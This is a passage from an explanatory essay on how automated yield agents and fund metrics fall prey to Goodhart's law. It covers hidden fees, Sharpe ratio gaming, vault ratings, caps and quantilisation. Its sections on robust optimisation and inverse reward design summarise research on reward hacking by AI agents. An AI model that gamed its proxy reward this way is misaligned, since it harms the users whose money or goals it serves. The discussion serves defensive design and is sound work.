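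### No advisory fee, no commission

Companies can also drop a fee and earn the money another way. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated service that chose and rebalanced clients' investments. Schwab advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the service kept part of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, which lent the cash out at a higher rate than it paid clients and kept the difference.

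Schwab's internal analysis had found that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, but Schwab did not tell them this between March 2015 and November 2018. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Of that, $135 million was a penalty, so the total does not measure what clients lost.

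Schwab replied that the service let investors choose to avoid an advisory fee by letting the company hold some of their money in cash, and that any sound investment strategy includes cash. Such a deal can be fair. Suppose a client has $10,000 invested, 10% of it in cash. If the client could have earned 3 percentage points more on that $1,000 without raising the portfolio's overall risk, the cash costs $30 a year, while an adviser charging 0.25% would cost $25. If the difference is only 2 points, the cash costs $20 and the free service is the better deal. Clients could not make this comparison properly without knowing what Schwab knew about the cash.

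The Schwab case resembles the structured products that European banks designed around a high headline rate, except that the attractive figure was a zero fee. The software followed its instructions, but according to the SEC, Schwab had set the amount of cash in the portfolios based on how much it wanted to earn.

Many brokers have also cut commissions on share trading to zero. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, tested what these free trades cost. Between December 2021 and June 2022, they used six accounts at five American brokers to place 85,000 simultaneous orders worth $16 million. Most orders were for about $100. They bought the same shares through different accounts, sold them about half an hour later, and varied which broker went first. They measured cost against the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the exchanges,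 which excluded general price movements during the half hour.

| Account | Commission | Cost of buying and selling, excluding commission | Per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | None | 0.072% | $0.72 |
| E*Trade | None | 0.197% | $1.97 |
| Fidelity | None | 0.234% | $2.34 |
| Robinhood | None | 0.314% | $3.14 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | None | 0.444% | $4.44 |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | Yes | 0.462% | $4.62 |

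An agent that ranked these accounts by commission would find a five-way tie at zero, although the most expensive commission-free account cost six times as much as the cheapest. The difference is $3.72 for someone who buys $1,000 of shares once and later sells them, and about $930 a year for an agent that buys and sells $1,000 of shares every trading day.

The results do not support paying a commission to get a better price, because the only account that charged one also got the worst prices. Avoiding commissions was right but not sufficient.

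Schwarz and colleagues found that the differences in price between brokers were far too large to be explained by "payment for order flow", a popular explanation for bad prices, in which a wholesaler pays a broker for the right to execute its customers' orders. Robinhood received about 0.12 cents more per share than TD Ameritrade, but its customers' prices were worse by 3.4 cents per share. The same wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. The researchers suspect that wholesalers offer better prices to brokers whose customers are less costly to trade with, but their evidence is only suggestive.

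Prices also vary within a single broker. In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) studied 150,000 trades and found large, lasting differences in the prices that wholesalers gave the same broker's orders. An agent could therefore pick the right broker and still get a bad price, depending on which wholesaler handled its order.

For large orders, a higher commission may be worth paying. Leinweber studied 13,651 share purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that an American pension fund made in 1991. Larger trades, which mostly went to brokers with higher commissions, cost less than expected. The study was observational, so those trades may have done well because they were large enough for somebody to watch closely, rather than because of the higher commissions.

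### When a low fee is a good guide

Investment funds with low fees have generally done better than those with high fees. Morningstar, a fund research firm, compares Australian funds by "success ratio", the share that survive and outperform. Among growth funds that hold a mix of assets, the ratio was 87% for the cheapest fifth and 14% for the most expensive. Financial Newswire's *The pervasive influence of fund fees* reports that the ratios for funds that buy large companies around the world were 67% and 29% over the five years to December 2025.

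Ptak's *Getting Stronger* examines why cheap American stock and bond funds do better. Over the ten years to November 2025, the cheapest and most expensive tenths of funds earned almost the same before fees, so fees explained nearly all of the gap in their returns. In the previous decade, differences in returns before fees had mattered much more.

This suggests a general condition. Let *F* be the fee that an agent compares and *H* be all the other costs, including forgone returns. If we fit a straight line through the available options, each dollar saved in fees lowers the total cost by

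1 + Cov(*F*, *H*) / Var(*F*)

dollars. Cov(*F*, *H*) is the covariance, which is negative if options with low fees tend to have high other costs, and Var(*F*) is the variance of the fees. If the other costs are unrelated to the fee, the formula gives 1, so a dollar saved is a dollar kept. Ptak's recent decade is close to this case. In the example with three routes, the formula gives about −5.9. Each dollar saved in fees went with almost six dollars of extra total cost.

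Bond funds are a partial exception in the Australian data, because the three middle fifths by fee did better than the cheapest fifth. Morningstar credits active managers, who coped better with a difficult market than the index funds that make up most of the cheapest fifth. Five years is a short period, and the result might reverse in a calmer one. But it shows that fees are a less reliable guide when cheap and expensive funds hold different investments.

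The condition is also more likely to fail when the seller decides which costs count as a fee, as Schwab did, or when a trade is large compared with the market. An agent choosing between pools has an advantage over a fund investor because the pools' formulas and balances are public. It can estimate the price impact of each route before it trades, so it has little reason to rank routes by fee alone. It will find it much harder to estimate the chance that a new service will lose the money.

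## Changing what the agent maximises

An agent that picks trading routes by fee can switch to total cost, because it can calculate most of that cost in advance. The designer of a yield agent can likewise replace the quoted APY with a better proxy. Different replacements address different variants of Goodhart's law, and some give vault operators a new figure to target.

### Realised returns and longer averages

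The simplest replacement for APY is the realised net return, which a designer can measure by tracking a test deposit from entry to withdrawal. It accounts for fees, slippage and the price at which the agent sold any reward tokens. In the earlier example of a 90-day deposit, the quoted APY was 12% and the realised return was 1.6% a year. Operators can't raise this figure by handing out tokens nobody will buy, so using it weakens the adversarial variant. It also accounts for the causal variant, provided the test deposit is as large as the real one.

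Averaging rates over time helps with the regressional variant. In the example with 20 pools, the noise in each quote had a standard deviation of 2 points, and the pool with the best quote returned 4.8%. Suppose each quote was a single day's reading. If the noise is independent from day to day, a 30-day average reduces the standard deviation to 0.37 points, and the chosen pool returns 5.8%. If busy spells last about ten days, a month contains only three independent readings, and the chosen pool returns 5.2%.

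However, averages react slowly. Ten days after a pool's rate drops from 8% to 2%, its 30-day average is still 6%. Realised returns also leave out losses that haven't happened yet, so ranking by past returns favours risky pools that have been lucky.

Sites often calculate a vault's return from its share price, but depositors may not be able to withdraw at that price. *Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the share price values the vault's assets at oracle prices, while withdrawals depend on what those assets would sell for.

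### Shrinking noisy quotes

An agent can also correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinking each quote towards the average for similar pools, as in the example with 20 pools. With real quotes, the designer first needs to estimate how much of the variation between pools is noise. Day-to-day variation within a pool gives a rough measure.

Shrinking can correct the ranking when some quotes are noisier than others, but it does nothing about distress or manipulation. Suppose the average is 4% and true returns have a standard deviation of 1 point:

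| Why the pool's quote is high | Quote | Standard deviation of noise | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lucky day | 9% | 3.0 points | 4.5% |
| Steady demand from borrowers | 6% | 0.5 points | 5.6% |
| Steady reward tokens | 14% | 0.5 points | 12.0% |
| Borrowers hold all the cash and will not repay | 20% | 0.5 points | 16.8% |

Shrinking the quotes correctly moves the lucky pool below the pool with steady demand. But the pool with no cash still ranks first, because the formula gives more weight to steady quotes, and the operator of a reward programme can keep the bonus perfectly steady.

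Under the designer's assumptions, the table's 14% quote would be almost nine standard deviations above the average. A careful agent would conclude that this pool doesn't belong in the group and stop instead of shrinking the quote. This check helps with the extremal variant, though an operator can avoid it by offering a smaller bonus.

### The Sharpe ratio

Investors often compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. If *x* is the return above the risk-free rate, the ratio is

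*S* = E[*x*] / √Var[*x*]

or the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. A yield agent that ranked pools by this ratio would avoid erratic ones, which helps with the regressional variant. But a strategy with steady gains and rare large losses looks excellent until a loss arrives.

Suppose a steady vault earns 0.25% a month more than an insured account, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A fragile vault earns 0.5% a month more, with the same standard deviation, but each month has a 1% chance of losing 60% of the deposits instead. On average, the fragile vault does worse than the insured account, but it has a 79% chance of going two years without such a loss. If it does, its annualised Sharpe ratio for that period would be about 6.9, against 3.5 for the steady vault.

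Even an investor with perfect foresight can have a lower Sharpe ratio than that. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knew which half of the firms in each American industry would do better over the coming year, and who spread money equally across industries. Using data from 1981 to 1999, they calculated that this analyst would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. The strategy never lost money, but the ratio counts the year-to-year variation in its gains as risk.

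A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the largest gains. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the strategy with the highest expected ratio when a manager can trade options. The manager sells other investors protection against large market falls and the right to the portfolio's largest gains. This takes no skill and produces regular modest profits with an occasional crash.

They give the example of Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas that boasted of having the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. According to the press account they cite, its manager promised profits of 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets and said the fund could lose money only if certain stocks fell by more than 30%. The strategy appears to have included selling protection against such falls. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

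Lending has a similar pattern of returns even when nobody is trying to game a score. A lender can earn at most the interest, but can lose much of the loan if the collateral falls far enough in value. Ranking lending pools by Sharpe ratio is therefore especially risky when their records contain no defaults.

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes two simpler tricks. A manager can spread a reported loss over several months, which leaves the average return unchanged but makes returns look less volatile. A manager who has had a lucky start to the year can also move everything into safe assets to protect the score. A vault whose share price cannot fall goes further than the first trick, because its record leaves out losses altogether.

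Maximising the Sharpe ratio can also hurt the investor even when the manager is honest. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) models a manager who maximises the ratio over a shorter period than the investor cares about. The investor's long-run result suffered significantly even when the two periods were not very different.

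### The manipulation-proof measure

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll, Spiegel, Goetzmann and Welch, 2007) shows that managers can substantially game popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. It then derives a measure that resists this manipulation.

Rácz sets out their conditions. The measure must give each fund a single score that depends on percentage returns, not on the fund's size. A manager with no special information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from a benchmark portfolio, though one with such information should be able to. The measure must also be consistent with standard theory about market prices.

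The formula that meets these conditions is

Θ = 1 / [(1 − *ρ*) × Δ*t*] × ln[(1 / *T*) × Σ ((1 + *r*ₜ) / (1 + *f*ₜ))^(1 − *ρ*)]

Here *r*ₜ is the fund's return in period *t*, *f*ₜ is the risk-free return, *T* is the number of periods and Δ*t* is the length of each in years. The number *ρ* measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is the yearly premium over the risk-free rate that a perfectly safe investment would need to get the same score.

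The formula prevents two ways of gaming the score. The score rises with returns, but each extra gain counts for less, so borrowing to take more risk does not automatically raise it. Each period counts separately, so a manager gains nothing by moving to safe assets just because last month went well.

With *ρ* = 3, the two vaults compare as follows:

| | Steady vault | Fragile vault before any loss | Fragile vault at its true odds |
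|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess return per month | 0.25% | 0.50% | −0.1% |
| Sharpe ratio, annualised | 3.5 | 6.9 | −0.06 |
| Manipulation-proof measure | 3.0% | 6.0% | −25% |

Calculated with the true odds of a large loss, the fragile vault's Sharpe ratio is only just below zero, while its manipulation-proof measure is −25%. The second measure gives so much weight to a month in which deposits shrink to 40% of their value that offsetting it takes about 530 ordinary months, and such a month occurs about once every 100 months.

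The main weakness, shown in the middle column, is that the manipulation-proof measure also ranks the fragile vault above the steady one before the first loss. Its guarantee applies to the expected score, which includes possible losses. An agent that compares a hundred two-year records will find many fragile vaults that have had no losses. The measure therefore helps with the adversarial variant when the record is long enough, but it doesn't correct for luck in a short record.

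The score also breaks down when an investment can lose everything. With *ρ* above 1, a total loss makes the score infinitely bad, so every pool with any chance of a total loss ties for last place when the true odds are used. One solution is to score the user's whole savings instead of each pool, and never to put them all in one pool.

Another possible remedy is to look for suspiciously good track records. Rácz explains the "doubt ratio", which is roughly twice the average excess return divided by its variance, plus one. Brown and colleagues found values above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests flagged 80% of those 34 as suspicious. But smooth returns are normal in lending, so a threshold designed for hedge funds would flag both the steady vault, with a doubt ratio of about 800, and the fragile one, with a ratio of about 1,600.

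### Vault ratings

A credit rating tries to estimate losses before they happen. Zbandut and Goldstein propose one for vaults, built from five measurements:

- how well the collateral covers the loans at the prices a forced sale would fetch
- how much depositors would lose as larger forced sales pushed prices down
- how likely utilisation is to reach 100% within a set period
- how much damage a wrong oracle price could do
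- how likely a congested blockchain is to stop liquidators from acting

The first measurement multiplies the reported coverage by 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the fraction by which the sale price is below the oracle price. In Resolv's main market, a borrower at the limit had collateral worth 109% of the loan according to the oracle. The exchange price was about 44% lower, so the true coverage was 61%. An agent using this figure would have stayed out of the market. Before the attack, though, the rating would have relied on past sales and stress scenarios, and none of the five measurements covers how well an issuer guards its keys.

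Zbandut and Goldstein combine the measurements using either an average, which suits calm periods, or a product, which is better when one failure can make the whole vault fail. If four components score 0.95 and the oracle scores 0.2, the simple average is still 0.80, but the product is 0.16.

The rating addresses the extremal and causal variants by looking for the distress behind a high rate. It leaves out the quality of the curator's decisions and the chance of a fault in the code. If *q* is the chance that the code fails and *L* is the expected loss otherwise, then

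total expected loss ≈ (1 − *q*) × *L* + *q*

because a code failure usually takes nearly everything. Zbandut and Goldstein cite an estimate of 0.13% a year for *q* at Morpho. If a vault's rating implies an *L* of 0.05%, most of its expected loss comes from something the rating doesn't measure.

A rating can also become a target. If agents choose the highest APY among vaults that score at least 0.80, curators have a reason to take as much risk that the score doesn't measure as they can while keeping the score at 0.80. American insurers similarly bought the riskier bonds within each rating category. Zbandut and Goldstein cite Carey and Hrycay's 2001 study of credit ratings, which found that strategic behaviour around grade boundaries could make actual default rates at least twice the estimated ones.

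Finding out whether the vault rating works will take years. The same study found that reliable default estimates for risky borrowers required at least twelve years of data, while most DeFi protocols are less than five years old.

### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

All of these scores commit the agent to one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the agent instead considers a set of possible goals and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set.

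The method starts from a reference policy, which for savings could be a default allocation. The set contains every possible true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under that policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is in the set, a new policy improves on the reference by at least

*r* × *P* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²)

where *P* is the improvement in the proxy and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. The result is in standard deviations of the true reward. A reliable proxy makes the first term larger. An unreliable one makes departures from the reference more costly.

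In this example, the default allocation puts a quarter of the money in each of four pools, which quote 3%, 4%, 5% and 8%. The table gives the guaranteed improvement:

| Share in each pool | If *r* is 0.9 | If *r* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 62.5% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.16 | −0.14 |

The agent should put everything in the 8% pool if quoted yields predict returns well, and spread the money if they don't. It would never enter a fifth pool that the default allocation leaves out, because the correlation places no limit on how bad that pool could be. This protects the user from the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, but it also keeps the agent out of every good new pool.

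Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. They compared it with the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which also penalises departures from a reference policy but relies on a single proxy. In this table, zero is the reference policy's score:

| Task | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
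| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.54 | −1.71 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Training a language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst case improved in all five tasks, though only slightly in the tomato task. The true reward fell in three of them because the method prepared the agent for goals that turned out not to be the real one. In the pandemic task, the new method did better than the reference policy, while the earlier method did worse. But every worst case was still below zero, so the new method never guaranteed that the agent would beat the reference policy.

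The results also depend heavily on *r*, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it when it is unknown. On the original scale of the tomato task, the reference policy scored 5.96. The new method scored 8.24 with *r* set to 0.4, but only 0.13 with *r* at 0.1 and 0.37 with *r* at 0.9.

They suggest estimating *r* from cases where the true reward is known, which a designer could do by comparing quoted yields with realised returns. With 50 independent pools and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. If none of the 50 pools has failed yet, the estimate will probably be too high. The estimate can also go out of date if operators change their behaviour once agents start using the method, as happened with £M3.

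### What "the best yield" is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an earlier way to handle uncertainty about the goal. The agent treats the stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their main example, a designer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought about lava. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the designer's choice of the second is no evidence that lava is acceptable. A robot that reasons this way can avoid the lava by taking the route that is best under the worst plausible interpretation of the reward.

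The formal version assumes that designers tend to choose instructions that work well in the situations they know:

P(instruction | goal) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the resulting behaviour under that goal)

A larger *β* means that the designer chooses instructions more carefully. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal given the instruction.

Suppose a user asks for "the best yield" when they could have asked for "the best insured yield". The agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to care only about yield or to insist on keeping the principal safe. If the user was looking at a list of insured accounts, both requests would lead to the same account, so the agent has no reason to change those odds based on the wording.

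Suppose the list had also included a risky pool paying 12%, and the best insured account paid 4.2%. Asking for "the best yield" would then lead to the risky pool, which is worth 12 points to the first kind of user and, say, −10 to the second. With *β* = 0.2, the probability that the user cares only about yield rises to 94%. The same request therefore justifies a risky deposit with this list but not with the original one.

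Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grid maps. Their agent ended up in lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when the designer had given it no way to recognise lava directly. The method also helped in a simple case of reward hacking, where two sensors that had always given matching readings began to give different ones. It worked less well when the agent saw only the output of a program that sorted the terrain into familiar types, because the program could misclassify lava as the target. An agent that sees only a pool's APY and its "low risk" label has a similar problem.

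This remedy mainly addresses the extremal variant, where the agent encounters options that the user never considered. It does not correct noisy quotes. It also works only if the agent's list of possible goals includes something close to the real one. If none of those goals includes a withdrawal date, the agent cannot infer that the user needs the money in March. Like the worst-case method, this remedy also makes the agent avoid good options that are unfamiliar.

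Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using this uncertainty well. A language-model agent can easily ask them. It could look for a decision where the plausible goals would lead to different choices, such as whether to enter the 12% pool, and ask the user about it.

### Who earns more from a high yield

A better proxy helps only if the people who run the agent want to use it. Suppose a curator earns 10% of the gains on a $100 million vault. A safe strategy yields 4%, which pays the curator $400,000 a year. A risky one yields 8% but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything. The risky strategy pays the curator an average of $760,000 in the first year but lowers the depositors' expected return before fees from 4% to 2.6%.

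The risky strategy still pays the curator more if the fees are delayed. If the curator receives three years' fees at the end, and nothing if the vault fails before then, the risky strategy pays about $2.06 million on average, compared with $1.2 million for the safe one. The curator would have to forfeit about $7.2 million after a failure for the two strategies to pay equally in a single year, but curators currently post no bond.

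*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, and can capture a sizeable part of the fees intended for skilled managers. The problem remains substantial even with delayed payment, clawbacks or penalties. Some performance measures do resist manipulation, but a vault that publishes a manipulation-proof score could still pay its curator in a way that rewards gambling.

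An agent's developer faces a similar temptation when trying to attract customers. In the example with 20 pools, an agent that shrinks its estimates would advertise a yield of 4.8%, while a rival that uses the raw quotes would put the money in the same pool but advertise 8.2%.

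## Limiting and monitoring what the agent may do

A developer can keep APY as the proxy and restrict what the agent may do to increase it. These limits are usually simpler than a new score, and the developer can add them without knowing exactly what the user wants. Each limit protects against a particular kind of loss but not others.

### Approved lists

An approved list limits the agent to named pools and vaults. This keeps it out of pools that strangers set up to trap deposits, and reduces optimisation pressure by giving it fewer options to search. But the list offers no protection once an approved pool becomes unsafe, as Resolv's lenders found.

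Giza publishes a list for developers of the protocols and vaults its agents may use. On Ethereum, it lists the lending protocols Aave, Compound and Fluid, 16 Morpho vaults and several Euler vaults. Users can pick a few of these and exclude the rest. One of the Morpho vaults is Gauntlet's USDC Core, which Pellicer says lost about $6 million when Resolv failed. The list doesn't show whether any Giza user had money there at the time. Approving a vault means trusting its curator, who can add new markets after Giza has finished its review.

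### Caps on markets and on what they share

If the agent may put no more than 5% of the funds in any one market, a total loss there costs the user at most 5%. The agent then needs at least 20 markets to invest everything.

The cap reduces the chance of a large loss, but not the average loss. If every market has a 2% chance of failing completely within a year, the user should expect to lose 2% whether the money is in one market or 20. With one market, the user has a 2% chance of losing everything. If the money is split evenly across 20 independent markets, losing 15% or more takes at least three failures, which has a probability of 0.7%.

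Markets are often not independent, though. If six of the 20 accept the same stablecoin as collateral, its failure could cost the user 30% of the portfolio even if every market is within its cap. A user who accepts at most a 1% chance of losing 15% could take the independent portfolio but not this one.

*Bottlenecked* (Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti, 2026) describes an attack in April 2026 that showed how one failure can reach several markets. A forged message caused a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, to release 116,500 rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. The attacker used some of it as collateral in lending markets, whose contracts still accepted it. About 85 minutes passed before those markets began to freeze.

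Morpho's second-generation vaults let a curator cap exposure to a shared source of risk. In Morpho's example, a vault places at most 20% of its assets in markets that depend on a particular new oracle. With the six markets above, a 10% cap on the stablecoin as collateral would have limited the loss to 10%. However, the curator has to know about the shared risk before setting the cap. A curator who set separate caps on Stream's xUSD and Elixir's deUSD would have treated them as unrelated, yet Elixir closed deUSD after Stream failed.

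Giza's controls are cruder. Developers can set a minimum number of protocols and cap each one by percentage or amount, but Giza's documentation lists no constraints on shared collateral, oracles or curators. Each vault counts as a separate protocol, so three vaults curated by Gauntlet would satisfy a three-protocol requirement. An agent could also meet that requirement with 90% in one vault and 5% in each of two others, because the default minimum share is 5%.

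### How exposure can outgrow a cap

Capping an allocator's actions does not always limit the vault's holdings. According to Morpho's *Liquidity Curation*, a second-generation vault checks its caps when it puts money into a market, and they are "not a continuously enforced ceiling" on exposure.

In Morpho's example, a vault has 100 in total assets, with 30 in one market. Depositors then withdraw 50, which the vault pays from its other holdings, so the same 30 is now 60% of the vault. If the market fails, the remaining depositors lose 60% of their money, even though no program ever allocated more than a 30% cap allowed. This is most likely in a crisis, when nervous depositors leave and the vault pays them from whatever it can sell or withdraw most easily. Unpaid interest also adds to a position without triggering a check.

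Lowering the cap, even to zero, blocks new allocations but doesn't withdraw money already allocated. Someone has to withdraw that money separately, when the market has cash. A user who wants to keep exposure below 30% therefore needs a program that keeps measuring the actual share and withdraws the excess.

Caps can also block harmless deposits. Suppose a vault holds $100 million, with $20 million in the market where it sends new deposits, and caps that market at 30%. A deposit of $12 million would bring the market to $32 million out of $112 million, or 28.6%. The vault rejects the deposit because it compares the $32 million with the old total of $100 million, which gives 32%.

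Caps are weakest when an oracle overvalues the collateral. In its security guidance, Morpho advises curators to monitor oracle prices against market prices and to be particularly cautious with oracles that the token's issuer updates. It also recommends automatically closing first-generation vaults to new deposits when the two prices differ significantly, which it calls the most effective automated protection. The curator should keep the vault closed until the failed market is off the vault's list.

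The stop protects new depositors from exposure to the problem, but it cannot recover money that borrowers have already taken. Morpho also leaves the curator to decide what counts as a significant difference. In Resolv's case the difference was about 44%, so almost any threshold would have worked, but a stablecoin that trades at 99 cents is harder to judge.

### Cash reserves, speed limits and price checks

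A minimum withdrawable balance protects users who may need their money at short notice. If a vault earns 5% on its loans and holds 20% of its assets as idle cash, its yield falls to 4%, but it can immediately repay the first fifth of deposits withdrawn. All depositors share this reserve, so it may run out before later withdrawals.

Withdrawals also depend on where a vault's cash is. Morpho's *Liquidity Curation with MarketV1AdapterV2* explains that a second-generation vault pays withdrawals from idle cash and then from one chosen market. If borrowers hold all the money in that market, withdrawals fail even when the vault's other markets have plenty of cash. Morpho advises curators to run a program that switches to the market with the most cash. Users can also force the vault to collect available cash from its other markets, sometimes for a small penalty.

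When no market has any cash, a user can exchange vault shares for a direct claim on the underlying loans. Morpho presents this as a guaranteed exit from the vault, but it doesn't help someone who needs cash that week to pay for a house.

Speed limits restrict how much money the agent can move in a given time. An agent that may put only 10% of the balance a day into unfamiliar markets can lose at most 10% in a bad one if somebody notices the problem within a day. The limit does little against slow losses, since losing 1% a day for 30 days takes 26% of the balance. The limit should apply only to deposits, or the agent would need ten days to withdraw the full balance. Morpho's newer vaults make this distinction. Curators can lower a cap at once, but may have to wait up to three weeks to raise one. Depositors need to check the waiting period because the curator can set it to zero.

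A price check compares a trade with an independent price before the agent signs it. With a tolerance of 0.5%, a $50,000 trade can lose at most $250 relative to that price. The reference price has to be independent to catch errors like YO's, where the program checked its trade only against its own bad quote. The equivalent for a deposit is the oracle comparison that Morpho recommends. Neither check would have revealed Stream's missing money before xUSD began to fall.

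### A separate program for leaving

The curator kpk uses one program to maximise yield and another to protect withdrawals. These goals can conflict. A market with 97% utilisation, for example, tends to offer a high yield but has only 3% of its deposits available to withdraw.

In its launch announcement, kpk (2025) describes two agents. The "Rebalancing Agent" moves money among approved markets to improve yield and maintain utilisation. The "Exit Agent" withdraws money when an oracle's price is out of date, cash runs short or prices diverge. kpk says the agents "are not AI systems but logic-based programmes", and each follows fixed rules with limited permissions.

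The exit program needs to override the rebalancing program, which might otherwise put the money back an hour later if the rate is high. To prevent this during the Resolv collapse, kpk's exit program set the market's limit to zero before it withdrew anything.

Morpho's newer vaults have a "sentinel" role that suits such a program. The sentinel can cancel pending changes, lower caps and move money from markets into idle cash, but it cannot raise a cap or approve a new investment, so Gauntlet's *Roles and Capabilities* calls the role "subtractive". If the sentinel were hacked or had a bug, the main cost would be lost interest. A $100 million vault earning 5% a year would lose about $96,000 in interest for each week its money sat in cash.

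kpk reports that during a soft launch, when a market for the euro stablecoin EURC ran short of cash, its program moved 20% of the vault's liquidity within seconds, while manually managed vaults took hours. It also claims that automation raised weekly yields by up to 46% in tests. Both figures come from a press release, and "up to" describes the best result. The Resolv collapse was a harder test of the exit program.

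### Asking the user

An agent can also ask before it does something unusual. human.tech's *Policy Controls*, the documentation for a wallet that agents can use, describes a daily limit on the value of transactions. The user must approve any transaction that would exceed the limit. A separate setting requires approval for transactions above a chosen level of risk.

The suggested starting limit is $50 a day. That may suit an agent that buys small services, but a yield agent that moves $10,000 at a time would need permission for every move. Raising the limit to $10,000 would avoid the interruptions but leave nothing to stop a bad move. Transaction size is therefore a poor trigger for requiring permission when an agent manages savings. It would be more useful to require permission when the agent is about to enter a market it has never used, accept a new kind of collateral, or follow a quote far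 above the others.

Approval also depends on what the user sees. A user who is asked only "Move to a pool paying 7.8%?" will probably judge the move by APY, just as the agent did. The request should also show what the collateral is, how much cash the pool has, and how long the higher rate must last to cover the cost of moving. The agent should be able to withdraw to cash without approval, because the user may not respond in time. USR collapsed within 17 minutes, when many users in Europe were asleep.

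Giza tells users that its agent watches rates across their selected markets and moves funds when it finds a better option, without asking them about each move. Users grant permission in advance through a "session key", which lets the agent sign certain transactions for them. Giza says that these keys work only with approved contracts and functions, limit transactions and expire, and that users can revoke them. Fungi Studio, another yield agent, describes similar restrictions.

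A correctly built session key stops the agent from sending money to a stranger, but it still allows the agent to deposit everything in an approved vault whose loans have gone bad.

### Stated safeguards and tested ones

These documents explain what the safeguards are supposed to do. Giza's pages on constraints and risks give no results from simulated failures, such as how much money an agent recovered after a false oracle price. Their remedy for oracle risk is to use protocols with reliable oracles, and their remedy for liquidity risk is to diversify.

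The documentation is also inconsistent. One page contains a warning to write the percentage cap with a ratio, but the example on another page uses an amount, so a developer should check that a cap works before relying on it. Giza also promises, in a passage about fees, that users always get back at least their principal. Presumably this means that fees never come out of the principal, because Giza says in its answers to users' questions that software bugs, oracle failures and shortages of cash can cause losses.

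Staking Rewards' *Evaluating Opportunities & Risks of AI Agents in On-Chain Yield Generation* found a similar gap in the performance claims for an autonomous yield product. The promoters had not disclosed their methodology, adjusted their figures for risk or obtained outside verification.

A developer could test many of these limits cheaply by replaying the public records of the Resolv collapse, running the same agent with and without each limit, and comparing how much users could withdraw afterwards. The test should also include ordinary busy days, to count how often the limits trigger unnecessarily.

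### Settling for less than the highest rate

The designer can also make the agent optimise less hard, for example by having it accept the first approved pool that quotes an APY of at least 5%. This strategy, known as satisficing, removes the reason to search a thousand pools for the highest quote. The agent could still make an extreme choice, because a pool that quotes 300% also meets the 5% minimum, so the designer needs to set a maximum too.

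Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise version called quantilisation. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts with a base distribution of ordinary choices, such as those a person might make. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction.

The earlier example with lucky days illustrates the benefit. There, 1% of pools had hugely inflated quotes. With 1,000 pools, choosing at random from a larger group near the top gives better results than taking the highest quote:

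| The agent picks at random from | Average return |
|---|---|
| The single highest quote | 4.0% |
| The top 1% | 4.3% |
| The top 10% | 5.4% |
| The top 50% | 4.7% |
| All 1,000 pools | 4.0% |

Most pools in the top 1% by quoted APY are there because a lucky day inflated their quotes. The top 10% includes these pools too, but about nine in ten of its pools are there mainly because they pay well.

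Taylor also proved a limit on the harm. If *q* is the fraction the agent picks from, no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Therefore

expected harm ≤ (1 / *q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

If one of 100 approved pools is a fraud that will take everything deposited in it, a random choice has a 1% chance of landing in it. If the fraud is among the ten highest quotes, an agent that picks at random from the top 10% has a 10% chance, the highest the bound allows. An agent that picks the highest quote may choose the fraud every time. The user could instead split the money equally over the top ten pools and lose 10% for certain, which is the same average loss without the risk of losing everything.

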